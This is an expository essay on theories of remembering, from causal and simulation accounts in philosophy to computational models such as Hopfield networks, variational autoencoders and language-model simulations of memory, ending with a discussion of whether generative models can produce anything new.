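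Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote the three conditions in full. In simpler terms, a person remembers an event if and only if:

1. She now represents the event, accurately within certain limits. She could do this by picturing it, describing it or painting it.
2. She observed the event. If it was something private, such as an itch, it was her own.
3. Her experience of the event produced a state in her, or a series of states, that helped to produce her present representation.

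Martin and Deutscher called a cause that contributes in this way "operative". An operative cause need not be necessary. If the woman at the birthday party had missed the lopsided cake, her sister might have described it to her, and she might picture the same cake today. But she did see the cake, and she remembers it if her own experience produced the picture.

The third condition needs tightening, because it doesn't clearly exclude the man who forgot an event and learned about it again from a friend he had once told. Martin and Deutscher considered requiring the chain of causes to stay inside the person's body, but rejected this rule. A student who can't remember some chemical formulae from a book could prick them into his palm with a hot needle and read them by touch in the exam. The chain never leaves his body, but he doesn't remember the formulae. They also imagined creatures who receive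 a metal box at birth and can remember only while connected to it. These creatures remember as we do, without consulting the box as the student consults his palm, although part of the chain lies outside their bodies.

Martin and Deutscher instead required a trace that is a "structural analogue" of what the person remembers, somewhat as the grooves of a gramophone record correspond to the music. The trace can be incomplete. According to Sutton and Windhorst, it needs only as many features as there are details the person can report.

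Michaelian and Robins explain why the trace has to carry content. Suppose a man called Roger goes to a magic show, where a hypnotist makes him highly suggestible. While he is still in this state, a friend describes the show to him and he accepts the description. The show left a change in Roger that helped to cause his present picture of it, but only by making him believe his friend. He would have believed a description of a circus just as readily. To exclude such cases, Martin and Deutscher required the trace to supply what the person remembers.

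### Michaelian's simulation theory

Michaelian set out the simulation theory in a 2016 book, *Mental Time Travel*. In *Naturalism and Simulationism in the Philosophy of Memory*, Andonovski and Michaelian give its two conditions for remembering an event. The person must currently represent the event, and a properly functioning "episodic construction system" must have produced the representation while aiming at an event from her personal past. This system is whatever in the brain builds scenes of particular events, including future and imaginary ones. It functions properly if it tends to produce accurate representations in normal conditions. "Aiming" means responding to certain cues, such as a question about what happened at the party.

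Neither condition includes a causal link to the event. Michaelian accepts that people usually draw on traces of the event they are remembering, but he denies that they must. As he and Robins present his argument, a memory of one party can include material from other parties, and the share that comes from the remembered party can be large or very small. The same process may be at work in all these cases, even when none of the content comes from that party. So the causal link doesn't mark a difference between real and merely apparent memory.

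The weighted average that describes memory for colours helps us judge Michaelian's argument. When the trace has a weight of 0.8, a trace that is 10 points higher raises a person's answer by 8. When the weight is zero, she gives the typical shade whatever she saw, as could anyone who knew the category. She could use the same procedure for every weight, as the argument supposes. Two cases can therefore share a process and still differ in an important way, since one answer may depend on the particular shade she saw while the other does not.

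Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, adds that if traces don't connect memories to past events, we have no explanation of why the two match so often. In the colour example, using the trace reduces the expected squared error from 400 to 80. But Michaelian can agree that memory is reliable largely because of traces, since such a system could still produce some accurate memories without one.

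### Photographs and diaries

McCarroll (2020) argues in *Remembering the Personal Past* that the simulation theory can't explain forgetting. If remembering only requires reliably constructing a representation from whatever information is available, then someone with enough photographs and accounts from relatives could always remember her past. Michaelian answers that a person forgets when she fails to produce a representation she should have produced. A simulation theorist could add that the brain can't use photographs the person hasn't looked at, and that it often lacks other information because traces have faded.

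That would explain why people forget, but it wouldn't fully answer McCarroll. Suppose the woman has lost every trace of the party and then reads about it in her old diary. A month later, she pictures the cake as the diary described it. On the causal theory, she has relearned the facts about the party but doesn't remember it. On the simulation theory, she isn't remembering if she only repeats the diary, because Michaelian requires her to contribute something herself. But McCarroll notes that once she has absorbed the information, she can use it to construct the party, and this can count as remembering.

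A diary can also revive a memory trace. Deutscher later described a version of the friend's story in which the man starts to recall the event for himself as he repeats what his friend told him, and senses that much more is about to come back. Sutton and Windhorst reply that a man who merely believes what his friend told him might have a similar experience, because his general knowledge could supply convincing details.

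Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by staging an event, waiting until the people who attended had forgotten it, and then giving them a written account that left out some details. They could give the same account to people who hadn't been there. If those who attended the event were more accurate about the missing details, they must have retained something from it. The fruit-fly experiment included a similar comparison.

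### Confabulation and misremembering

Bernecker argues that falsity doesn't define confabulation, because a confabulated story can be true by luck, although patients who confabulate usually tell false ones. In an example he takes from Martin and Deutscher, Kent has a car accident, then loses his memory of it in a second one. A hypnotist makes him believe that he once had an accident at a certain time and place, and the details match the first accident by coincidence, so Kent's belief is accurate even though he isn't remembering.

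Some philosophers say instead that confabulated memories are ill-grounded, meaning that the person has no good reason to trust them. Bernecker objects that genuine memories can be ill-grounded too. In his example, Jill learns that John F. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963, but her friends later trick her with good but misleading evidence that it happened in 1964. If she still recalls the date as 1963, she remembers correctly, although she is no longer justified in believing it.

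Bernecker's own test is whether a different experience would have led to a different apparent memory. He applies it to Jane, whose depression makes her remember every friendly person as unfriendly. She meets Jennifer, who really is unfriendly, and later recalls this correctly. Her experience helped cause the memory, but she would have recalled Jennifer as unfriendly even if Jennifer had been friendly. Bernecker concludes that Jane doesn't remember Jennifer's unfriendliness.

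Bernecker's test doesn't exclude everything the causal theory is supposed to exclude. Suppose the hypnotist knows about Kent's accident and would only describe it correctly. Then Kent's belief does depend on what happened. Bernecker is inclined to accept such indirect causes if the dependence holds across a wide enough range of possible changes. But reading an honestly kept diary would create the same dependence, so the test needs a further condition to separate remembering from relearning. Bernecker also says that a trace must store the experience, but this requirement is hard to reconcile with accepting the hypnotist's description as a suitable cause.

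Michaelian holds that people confabulate when their memory system is working unreliably, whether or not the result is true, and misremember when it is working reliably but produces something false. His definitions give the same results as Bernecker's test for Jane and for the first version of Kent's story. The two accounts differ over a patient who invents most of his past but once draws on an intact trace and gets an event right. He remembers that event by Bernecker's test, but Michaelian's definition counts it as accurate confabulation because the patient's memory system is generally unreliable.

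Many ordinary memories are partly true. Suppose the woman recalls the lopsided cake correctly but also recalls singing that never happened. Michaelian would say that she misremembers the party. Bernecker holds that a memory can lose detail but can't become false. Someone who saw a blue jay in a tree, for example, may later remember only a bird. He could accept that the woman remembers the cake, but he would have to deny that she remembers the singing. In an earlier theory, Michaelian took a middle position, allowing a memory to include new content as long as some of the memory's content came from the original experience.

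Sutton and Windhorst describe a witness to a car crash in poor light who remembers a green car as blue. After someone tells him it was green, he remembers it as green. His new memory is more accurate, but the mistaken blue came from his experience of the crash and the green didn't. A causal theorist could judge each detail separately and say that he remembers the crash but not the colour. That doesn't work when a remembered shade is a weighted average of the trace and the typical shade, because no part of the shade comes from the trace alone. The causal theorist would then have to say how large the trace's share must be, or accept any share above zero.

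### A story your parents told you

Suppose a man knows about his childhood visit to the CN Tower only from his parents. He now pictures the view vividly and feels as if he is reliving it, but he has no memory trace of the visit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what makes a memory episodic from what makes it a memory at all. His picture may resemble episodic memory in every way he can notice, but that doesn't show that he remembers the visit.

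On the causal theory he doesn't remember, but on the simulation theory he may, if a reliable system built the scene. Michaelian went further in 2016 and accepted that someone can "in principle remember an entire episode that one did not experience", for instance because they were too young at the time. In 2022 he dropped the requirement that the event belong to the person's own past. Andonovski and Michaelian give the example of someone remembering her grandparents' experiences in the Second World War, though they expect detailed and accurate memories of this kind to be very rare.

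McCarroll thinks such results count against the theory, and compares them with Salvador Dalí's claim to remember life in the womb. But Dalí's claim is a poor test, because a simulation theorist can deny that his brain could reliably construct that period. The man at the tower is a harder case, because his parents may have given him plenty of accurate information.

### What kind of trace?

Evidence about how the brain stores memories also challenges Martin and Deutscher's account of traces. As Langland-Hassan notes in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, several past experiences can shape a single trace. It is then unclear how the trace could connect a memory to one particular event.

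Markus Werning keeps the causal link but gives up the stored content. His "minimal traces" hold information linked to the order in which place cells in the hippocampus fired. According to Andonovski and Michaelian, these traces represent nothing by themselves, but they act at recall and are supposed to make accurate memories reliably more likely. A phone number similarly leads to one particular person without describing them. To exclude Roger's hypnosis, Werning would need to show that a minimal trace affects which scene a person constructs, not merely her readiness to construct one.

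Andonovski and Michaelian reply that the evidence for such traces comes mostly from simple material remembered over short periods. They also point out that a pattern of brain activity could return without the original activity having caused it. The experiments in which researchers switched tagged cells on and off in mice partly address the second point, but they don't show that every memory needs a trace.

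Felipe De Brigard, who calls himself a simulation theorist, treats a trace as a disposition, a tendency of the brain to produce certain activity given a suitable cue. He argued in 2024 that this view could end the dispute, since causal theorists would be right that memory needs traces and simulation theorists would be right that people construct what they remember. Critics replied in 2025 that both sides already accept both claims. The remaining dispute is whether a memory must have a causal link to the event. De Brigard hasn't said whether it must, so his theory could belong to either side.

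The critics separated three questions, which different theorists answer in different combinations:

| | Do memory and imagination differ in kind? | Is a causal link to the event necessary? | What are traces like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Deutscher | Yes | Yes | Each carries the content of one event |
| Michaelian | No | No | They provide material for construction |
| Werning | Yes | Yes | They are tied to one event but have no content |
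| Langland-Hassan, in later work | No | Yes | They have content, but several events can shape one trace |
| De Brigard | No in 2014, less clear now | Not stated | They are dispositions without stored content |

De Brigard's recent doubts about the first question are empirical. He no longer thinks that a single system produces all remembered and imagined events, but he still thinks that remembering and some kinds of imagining need a healthy hippocampus.

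### Typical causes

Langland-Hassan's *What Sort of Imagining Might Remembering Be?* argues that "imagining" has several meanings, and that only one of them makes it interesting to claim that remembering is imagining. In that sense, the claim is that people who remember are putting together a new representation, as they do when they picture next year's party, and this is disputed. Two other senses are uncontroversial. Everyone agrees that people have mental images when they remember, and that remembering differs from thinking of something without taking it to be real, because a memory is faulty if the event didn't happen that way.

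Langland-Hassan then argues that even this dispute is smaller than it looks. He favours functionalism, which defines a mental state by its typical causes and effects. A visual experience of a cake is typically caused by a cake, but someone who hallucinates a cake still has that kind of experience. In the same way, we could define episodic memory as the kind of state that a trace of an event typically causes, and that typically leads a person to judge that she witnessed the event. A particular state could then count as a memory even if no trace caused it.

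Michaelian could accept this definition, since he says that people often draw on information from the event itself. He and a functionalist would then disagree only about whether to call unusual cases, such as that of the man at the tower, successful memories. Langland-Hassan concludes that remembering is probably not constructive imagining, because traces typically cause memories and don't typically cause imaginings.

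Memory traces may typically cause imagining too. When the woman imagines a party in the park, she may well use her traces of the lopsided cake and of a recent walk. Langland-Hassan considers this possibility the best hope for those who think memory and imagination are the same kind of thing. But even if traces typically cause both, remembering a party would still typically involve a trace of that party, while next year's party can't have left one because it hasn't happened yet.

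### Evidence and definitions

The claim that remembering and imagining are the same kind of thing is easiest to test if it means that one brain mechanism produces both. Brain scans show that they share a network, but some patients with severe amnesia can still imagine well, which suggests that the mechanisms are at least partly separate. Even if one mechanism produced both, remembering could still require a causal link to the past event. The same printer can print a photograph of a cake and a drawing of an imaginary one, but only the photograph depends on a real cake.

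Evidence could also show how often people have vivid, accurate memories without any trace of the event. The comparison between people who attended a staged event and people who only read about it would be a start. If such memories were common, causal theorists would find it harder to dismiss them as oddities. If they almost never occurred, the two theories would agree about nearly every actual memory.

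No experiment of this kind can show whether the rare exceptions should be called "remembering". In *Remembering "Remembering"* (1989), Deutscher recalls that he and Martin set out to "define what it is to remember". Their cases are meant to reveal what we already mean by the word. Andonovski and Michaelian instead want to describe a system that scientists study, and they treat the causal link as a hypothesis about it. They argue that evidence should override intuitions about the word when the two conflict, and cite early experiments suggesting that people may have no single, clear concept of memory. In a 2017 overview quoted by Langland-Hassan, Michaelian and Denis Perrin accept that the debate may end in a "clash of intuitions over the necessity of causation".

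The causal link would still matter if everyone adopted Michaelian's definition. Two guests who each saw the lopsided cake can confirm each other's accounts, but two people who only heard about it from the same sister can't, however vividly they picture it, because if she was wrong, both of them are. Andonovski and Michaelian agree that separating memories of one's own past from other memories can be useful, for instance when someone testifies in court, but they don't think the distinction reflects a basic difference in how the brain produces them.

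## How can one network both recall and invent?

Michaelian's theory assumes that a single system can build both remembered and imagined scenes. Several research groups have built small computer models of such a system, in which the same parts produce accurate recall, typical errors and new examples. The idea is therefore workable, though the brain may work differently.

### Retrieving one pattern or blending several

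The simplest of these models stores patterns and completes them from fragments. The original version, which John Hopfield described in 1982, works poorly when the patterns resemble each other. *hopfield layers*, a guide from the machine-learning group ml-jku in Linz, gives an example with pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. In theory the network should hold about 570 of them, but retrieval went wrong with only six because the pictures were too similar.

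Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, built on later improvements to design a modern Hopfield network that separates similar patterns much better. Its output is an average of all the stored patterns, weighted by how well each one matches the cue. Write *x<sub>i</sub>* for the stored patterns and *q* for the cue:

$$q_{\text{new}} = \sum_i w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(\beta\,x_i \cdot q)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\,x_j \cdot q)}$$

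The match *x<sub>i</sub> · q* comes from multiplying the pattern and the cue entry by entry and adding the results. The formula on the right, called softmax, turns the matches into positive weights that sum to 1. The number *β* sets how strongly the weights favour the best match.

Suppose the network stores *A* = (1, 1, −1, −1) and *B* = (1, −1, 1, −1), and the cue is (1, 1, −1, 0), which is *A* with its last entry missing. The cue's match with *A* is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3, and its match with *B* is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If *β* is 2, *A* gets 99.97% of the weight and the output is (1, 0.999, −0.999, −1), so the network recalls *A* almost exactly, including the missing entry.

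If *β* is 0.1, *A* gets only about 60% of the weight and *B* gets 40%. The output is then about (1, 0.2, −0.2, −1), which is not one of the stored patterns. If we keep feeding the output back in as the next cue, the middle entries shrink towards zero and the network settles on (1, 0, 0, −1). This is the plain average of *A* and *B*, which keeps only what they share. In this example, the network can settle on *A* or *B* separately only if *β* is above 0.5.

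Ramsauer and colleagues showed that larger networks can likewise settle on a single stored pattern, an average of several similar patterns, or an average of all of them. So the same network, following the same rule, can produce either an old pattern or a new one.

But a blend isn't always a sensible invention. If one photograph shows a cake leaning left and another shows a cake leaning right, averaging them pixel by pixel gives two faint, overlapping cakes, not one upright cake. Similarly, when ml-jku lowered *β* from 8 to 0.5, the network returned several pictures superimposed. To produce an upright cake, a network needs some way to represent how far a cake leans.

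The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses the same rule, called attention. According to *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025), the two match exactly when *β* is one over the square root of the pattern's length and the transformer's learned adjustments to the cue and patterns are left out. However, the patterns that attention searches come from the text the model is currently processing, not from a store of its training data.

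### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder can learn a factor such as lean. Its encoder turns a picture into values for a small number of latent variables, and its decoder turns these values back into a picture. Training adjusts both so that the output resembles the input. Because there are far fewer latent variables than pixels, the network can't copy every pixel, and it does best by finding factors that each account for many pixels. If one of these factors is lean, a value halfway between those of the two cakes should decode into an upright cake.

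For each latent variable, the encoder gives a mean and a standard deviation, and the network draws a value from that range. Training then minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\text{loss} = \text{reconstruction error} + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The second term is a penalty for departing from a standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The number *λ* sets the penalty's weight. For one latent variable with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the penalty is ½(*m*² + *s*² − 1) − ln *s*. It is zero if the encoder gives the standard bell curve for every picture, but then the latent variable carries no information about which picture it was. Recording a typical value precisely (*m* = 0, *s* = 0.1) gives a penalty of about 1.8, and recording an unusual value just as precisely (*m* = 2, *s* = 0.1) gives a penalty of about 3.8.

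Without the penalty, the encoder could scatter the training pictures far apart, and a point in one of the gaps might decode into nonsense. The penalty packs them together, so that most points drawn from the bell curve decode into something plausible. To produce a new picture, we skip the encoder, draw random values for the latent variables and decode them. This is called sampling. (Most current image generators use a different method, diffusion.)

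So the decoder does the same thing in recall and invention. The network recalls an old picture when the values it decodes come from encoding a fragment of that picture, and makes something new when they come from anywhere else.

### Learning from replayed memories

Spens and Burgess combined the two kinds of network in their 2024 model. A modern Hopfield network represents the hippocampus, and a variational autoencoder represents a system that lies mostly in the neocortex but needs the hippocampal region to turn latent variables back into an experience. The main simulation had three steps:

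1. The Hopfield network stored 10,000 computer-drawn scenes, each with one object in a coloured room, after a single exposure to each.
2. To simulate neural replay, the researchers gave this network random noise. With *β* at 20, it nearly always settled on one of the stored scenes.
3. They trained an autoencoder with 20 latent variables on 10,000 of these replayed scenes.

The autoencoder could then restore a scene from a damaged version without help from the Hopfield network. It could also produce scenes that were not in its training set. The researchers chose two old scenes and decoded points on the line between their latent values, which gave a series of intermediate scenes. They also used arithmetic on the latent values:

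$$z_{\text{new}} = z_A + (z_B - z_C)$$

If scenes *B* and *C* are identical except that *B* has a sphere where *C* has a cylinder, adding the difference (*B* − *C*) to scene *A* turns its cylinder into a sphere without changing the colours.

The decoder that makes new scenes also distorts old ones. When the researchers trained the model on handwritten digits without labels, the images it recalled of each digit were more alike than the originals. It also recalled unusually close or distant views of a scene as nearer to the usual distance, as people sometimes do. Twenty or so numbers can't record every quirk of a picture, so the decoder fills in what is typical.

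Slow training can't explain all such errors, because people can recall words that weren't on a list within minutes of learning it. Spens and Burgess therefore extended the model so that existing knowledge affects storage from the start. In this version, the hippocampus stores the latent values for a scene plus any pixels that the autoencoder predicted badly. In a summary for general readers, they illustrate this with the memory of a day at the beach. The concepts "beach" and "sea" cover most of the scene, so the brain needs to store in detail only the unpredicted parts, such as a particular sandcastle.

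The researchers could change how large the autoencoder's error in predicting a pixel had to be before the hippocampus stored that pixel. Allowing larger errors saved space but made recall more typical. When they gave the extended model lists of related words, it often recalled the related word that had been left out, and did so more often for longer lists, as people do. It also forgot some words from the lists and added others that weren't on them.

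Replay in the 2024 model is close to perfect playback because the Hopfield network returns stored scenes. All the invention happens in the autoencoder, so the model doesn't explain why replay in rats so often differs from the routes they have run.

### A gist and some surprising details

Pictures have no order of events, so Spens and Burgess turned to stories for their 2026 model. Mistral 7B, a language model that others had already trained, now stands in for the neocortex. To store a story, a small additional network compresses it into a gist vector, a list of numbers that takes up the space of one token (a word or piece of a word) in the language model's input. The model's hippocampus keeps this vector along with the phrases that are hardest to predict from the gist.

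To find those phrases, the researchers measured each one's perplexity given the gist. For a phrase of *n* tokens, where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability that the model gave to token *k*, perplexity is:

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{-1/n}$$

If a phrase has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is 10, the same as if the model had chosen each token from ten equally likely ones.

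At recall, a cue such as the story's first line retrieves the nearest gist vector and its details, and the language model writes the story from them. In one example, a girl called Melody visits an aquarium. The gist didn't predict that she napped on the way, so the hippocampus stored the nap separately. In the recalled story, Melody still napped, but she also liked the shark tank best, which was not in the original.

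The researchers tested recall of 500 very short stories with five amounts of storage: nothing, the gist alone, the gist with one detail, the gist with three details, and the full text. Recall was generally more accurate when more was stored, and the gist with a few details was a compromise between storing nothing and storing the full text. They measured accuracy by converting the original and recalled stories into vectors and comparing their directions. This captures overall similarity of meaning, but a recalled story could probably score well despite getting an important fact wrong.

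In another test, the researchers stored only the gists, had the language model reconstruct the stories, and then trained it on its own reconstructions to simulate consolidation. In one story, Jane is nervous about her new job, oversleeps on the first day, arrives an hour late and makes a bad impression. The version rebuilt from the gist kept the oversleeping but added that Jane got lost looking for the building. After long training, the model could tell the story without the gist, and it still included Jane's trouble finding the office, so it had learned the invented detail as part of the memory. When the researchers then trained it on other stories, it forgot this one and instead described Jane saving for a house.

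The model also learned facts about the stories during training. Before training, its answer to why Jane was late for work was traffic, which would be a reasonable guess about anyone. Afterwards, its answer was that she had overslept.

The simulation of Bartlett's experiment tests the role of background knowledge more directly. The researchers trained five copies of the language model, each on 1,000 Wikipedia articles about a different subject (politics, health, the universe, sport or nature). Nobody could give five groups of people such different knowledge. The researchers then trained every copy on "The War of the Ghosts" and gave it the opening words. The copy trained on sport produced a version in which the men played football and the Egulac side won. In the health version, a doctor bandaged the wounded man. Since the copies differed only in their Wikipedia articles, those articles must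 explain why they made different errors.

The amount of distortion in the copies of the story is less informative because it depended partly on a setting the researchers chose. That setting, temperature, controls how random a language model's choices are, and the number of new words rose with it. The researchers still found some distortion when the model always picked the most likely token.

If the same network generates both old memories and new stories, a person would need a way to tell them apart. Spens and Burgess suggest that a memory may feel familiar because the network predicts it well, having trained on it. However, a rehearsed imagined event could feel familiar for the same reason. Details that only the hippocampus has kept would be a better sign that the event happened. Spens and Burgess leave open whether an accurate scene without such details counts as an episodic memory.

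### Lossy compression

Storing a gist and rebuilding the rest is a form of lossy compression, which saves space by permanently discarding information. Rate-distortion theory, developed in the 1950s, describes the lowest distortion any such method can achieve at a given rate. The rate is the average amount of information kept, in bits, and the distortion is the average error in the reconstruction.

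For a quantity that follows a bell curve with variance *σ*², when we measure distortion by squared error, this limit is:

$$D = \sigma^2 \times 2^{-2R}$$

The blues in the earlier example had a variance of 400, so the limit on error is 400 with no information, 100 with one bit and 25 with two. The woman's imprecise trace, with a standard deviation of 10, holds about 1.16 bits, for which the limit is 80. Her error is exactly 80 when she averages the trace with the typical shade, so no other method could do better with the same amount of information.

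A variational autoencoder makes a similar trade-off. Its reconstruction error is the distortion, the penalty limits the rate, and *λ* sets how strongly information is penalized. Nagy and colleagues argue that such networks have made rate-distortion theory much more useful to memory researchers. Ordinary image compression such as JPEG makes blocky errors that human memories don't contain. A compression method that has learned how the world usually looks makes errors of meaning, as people do when they remember the Monopoly man with a monocle he never had.

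The theory also predicts that experts remember better than novices, but only when the material follows patterns the experts know. Studies of chess positions and invented words found this. The theory also allows some errors to matter more than others, depending on a person's goals. As people learn to sort things into categories, they remember the features that determine the category more accurately and the irrelevant ones less accurately.

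Nagy and colleagues use the example of someone learning to use an unfamiliar coffee pot to show why a brain can't take its knowledge of the world for granted. She remembers the beans and the grind from each attempt but forgets the water temperature, which never seemed to matter. One day the coffee tastes terrible because the water was too cold at the start. She can't work this out by comparing it with earlier attempts, because she has forgotten their water temperatures. Nor could she keep track of every possible explanation, because even four variables can affect each other in 543 different ways, and five in about 29,000.

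One proposal is that semantic memory works with one explanation at a time, and that episodic memory keeps surprising events in case that explanation is wrong. Some evidence comes from simulated learners that had to work out how many species a series of animals belonged to. A learner with only a general model tended to settle on too few. Storing a small number of individual animals helped a lot, and it helped more when the learner stored only surprising ones.

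In those simulations, the store kept perfect copies. Nagy and colleagues suggest that the brain instead compresses every event, but surprising ones less. Nobody has tested whether such partly compressed memories would still help a learner recover from a wrong explanation. The 2026 model of Spens and Burgess doesn't test this because it saves the same number of details from every story, however surprising.

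### What *GENESIS* adds

*GENESIS* uses two variational autoencoders, each with limited capacity. One represents the cortex and compresses each item. The other represents the hippocampus and compresses the item's key, a label the model uses to find the item. A separate store holds each key with its item.

Memory can fail in two separate ways in this model. When the researchers reduced the capacity of the cortical network, the model recalled every red 5 as nearly the same red 5. When they reduced the capacity of the hippocampal network, the keys became harder to tell apart and the model more often failed to find the right item, especially in long lists. But the items it did find were no less detailed. The researchers predict that, in people, distraction during learning will likewise make memories more typical, while disrupting the hippocampus will make them harder to retrieve.

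They also tested invention, using handwritten digits in five colours. In each of 50 runs, they removed one pairing, such as every red 5, from the training pictures. The cortical network could still draw a red 5, and separate networks trained to recognise digits and colours identified such pictures correctly. A weighted average of stored pictures couldn't have produced a red 5, since blending a blue 5 with a red 3 gives a purplish smudge.

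However, the researchers had given the network digit and colour as separate labels, so it didn't have to learn that a picture of a 5 has a shape and a colour that can vary independently. Learning that is arguably the hardest part of the problem. Spens and Burgess's 2024 model learned its latent variables without such labels, so its new scenes are better evidence that a network can learn the parts on its own.

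*GENESIS* can invent in two ways. It can draw a red 7 from general knowledge, or it can take the handwriting of a particular 7 it has stored and change the colour. Pictures made the second way looked more like the stored originals, which was almost bound to happen because they reused the originals' latent values. Similarly, a woman imagining next year's party might picture a typical cake, or the lopsided one she remembers with different icing.

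### How much the models explain

Spens and Burgess propose that general knowledge comes from replayed memories, but Mistral 7B already contained a great deal of knowledge about offices, alarm clocks and first days at work before they gave it any memories. The story simulations therefore show how such knowledge affects memory, but not where it comes from. Mistral 7B's training data may even have included "The War of the Ghosts", since many websites reprint it. Spens and Burgess claim only that some network trained to predict replayed sequences could explain the data, not that language models mirror the brain.

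They partly answer the objection with a smaller language model, GPT-2, which they trained from scratch on routes through 100,000 artificial maps. Each map was a three-by-three grid with random names for the places. The network could then work out where a route would end on a map it had never seen, and to some extent on larger grids. It could also combine two memories. If one memory placed *cd* east of *ab* and *ef* south of *cd*, and another placed *gh* west of *ef*, the network could infer that going north from *gh* leads to *ab*, a step that appears in neither memory. It did better with both memories than with one.

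In these tests, though, the hippocampus stored routes in full. So one simulation shows knowledge developing from replay, and others show knowledge distorting compressed memories, but none shows the whole process.

Both models also assume, without simulating it, that the hippocampus discards a memory once the neocortex can roughly reproduce it. The simulated hippocampus in the 2026 model retrieves almost perfectly, so all the errors come from compression or from the neocortex, whereas people often can't retrieve a memory at all. The language model also forgets old stories faster than people do when it learns new ones. Only the network that a gist vector was made for can decode it, so old gists should gradually become unreadable as the neocortex learns, unless something updates them. *GENESIS* leaves out consolidation altogether, and its cortical network is trained in advance.

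Another difficulty is that very different models make the same errors. A variational autoencoder recalls a typical 4 because its decoder has learned what 4s look like in general, and this knowledge has replaced its records of individual 4s. A Hopfield network with a low *β* could also return a typical 4, but it still has an exact record of every 4 and averages many of them only at recall. So although people's memories drift towards the typical, we can't tell from this whether the brain still has accurate records.

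New combinations are more informative, because averaging whole records can't produce a sensible red 5. But they show only that the brain has something like latent variables for imagining, and it might still use exact records for remembering.

The models also differ on which memories should move to the neocortex. In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) simulated a "student" network that learns about its surroundings from a "notebook" of stored experiences. The notebook recalled its contents accurately but was poor at predicting anything new. In a fully predictable world, more replay always improved the student's predictions. In a partly random world, too much replay made them worse, because the student began to learn chance details of particular experiences as if they were rules. In a very random world, even a little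 replay could be harmful.

Sun and colleagues propose that the brain stops consolidating a memory when further learning would no longer help it predict new situations. The neocortex might then never learn the unpredictable parts of an event, which would stay in the hippocampus permanently. In Spens and Burgess's 2024 model, the neocortex can eventually learn those parts too, and then it no longer needs the hippocampal trace. Researchers could compare the two accounts by asking people with hippocampal damage about odd, one-off details of events from long before their injury, if someone recorded those details at the time.

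## What counts as new if every part is old?

*GENESIS* drew a red 5 without ever having trained on one. A sceptic could say that this was nothing new, since the network had already seen plenty of 5s and plenty of red digits. The same objection applies to image generators and language models in general:

1. A generative model has only the parts that it took from its training data.
2. It can only rearrange these parts.
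3. Rearranging old parts never makes anything really new.
4. So a generative model never makes anything new.

Some researchers who build these systems accept something close to the second premise. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026), a paper about making image generators more creative, attributes most of their apparent creativity to recombining concepts and styles from the training data. That doesn't settle whether recombining can produce something new.

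### Hume and the missing shade of blue

The philosopher David Hume made a similar claim about people in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argued that the mind can create only by "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing" what experience supplies. Someone who imagines a golden mountain joins the ideas of gold and a mountain. He thought we form even the idea of God by increasing without limit the goodness and wisdom we find in our own minds. He noted that blind people have no idea of colours, and he challenged his opponents to name an idea that experience hadn't supplied.

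If people only rearrange what experience gave them, and rearranging never makes anything new, then no person has ever made anything new. A sceptic could accept this, but the argument would then not distinguish a language model from Shakespeare. People do seem to depend heavily on what they already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) reports that when researchers ask people to draw people who don't exist, the drawings usually still have heads, limbs and eyes.

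The philosopher Carl Hausman set a higher standard for people, holding that nobody could predict or explain a truly creative product from earlier events, even in principle. Maria Kronfeldner replied that a predicted thing is still new when it comes into existence. Under Hausman's standard, a good poem would also seem to count as creative only if it had no natural explanation.

The comparison with people shows that if people make new things, and Hume was right about how they do it, then the third premise is false. It doesn't prove that generative models make new things.

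Hume also described a counterexample to his own view. A man who has seen every shade of blue except one notices a gap when he sees the others arranged from darkest to lightest. Hume thought the man could imagine the missing shade without having seen it. He dismissed the case as too "singular" to change his general rule, but there could be a similar gap in anything that varies by degrees, such as pitch or length.

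Hume could have said that the man makes the missing shade by lightening a darker one, which would be a kind of "diminishing". That would save his claim about what the mind can do, but it wouldn't help the sceptic, because if diminishing can produce a shade that was never in the man's stock, he isn't limited to rearranging the stock.

Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on image generators in *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*. They trained a generator on 60,000 photographs of faces, after using several classifiers to filter out slight smiles. Without steering, it mostly produced clearly smiling or clearly unsmiling faces. When the researchers steered it towards "smiling" and "not smiling" at the same time, it produced slight smiles.

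The filter could have missed some slight smiles, so the researchers repeated the test with pictures they drew by computer. Each showed a white circle on a black background, always in the left fifth or the right fifth. With the same kind of steering, about 78% of the generator's pictures had a circle somewhere in between.

A generator can make a smiling face with short hair by combining two features from its training data. A slight smile is different because the training data included only the extremes of smiling. The circle experiment is cleaner, but it is a weaker parallel to Hume's blue because it puts an old circle in a new place, which Hume called transposing. Deschenaux and colleagues also found that their generators did poorly at filling some gaps, such as the intermediate positions of a rotating three-dimensional object.

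### The size of the parts

The third premise can seem obviously true or false, depending on how big the parts are. A novel can be new even though all its letters and nearly all its words are old. But if every paragraph is old, somebody has copied them, even if no earlier book had them in that order.

We can roughly measure this by how much the maker chose. Suppose a writer composes a 100-word passage from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Each choice carries up to log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits, so the passage could contain about 1,330 bits of her choices. An editor who instead picks a finished 100-word paragraph from a library of a million makes a choice of only about 20 bits. Both end up with 100 old words, but nearly everything about the editor's paragraph was settled before he chose it. The writer's true figure is lower than 1,330 because words in a sentence are partly predictable, and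 it doesn't measure how well she chose.

By the same reasoning, an image generator that combines small patches has far more to settle than one that pastes in whole objects.

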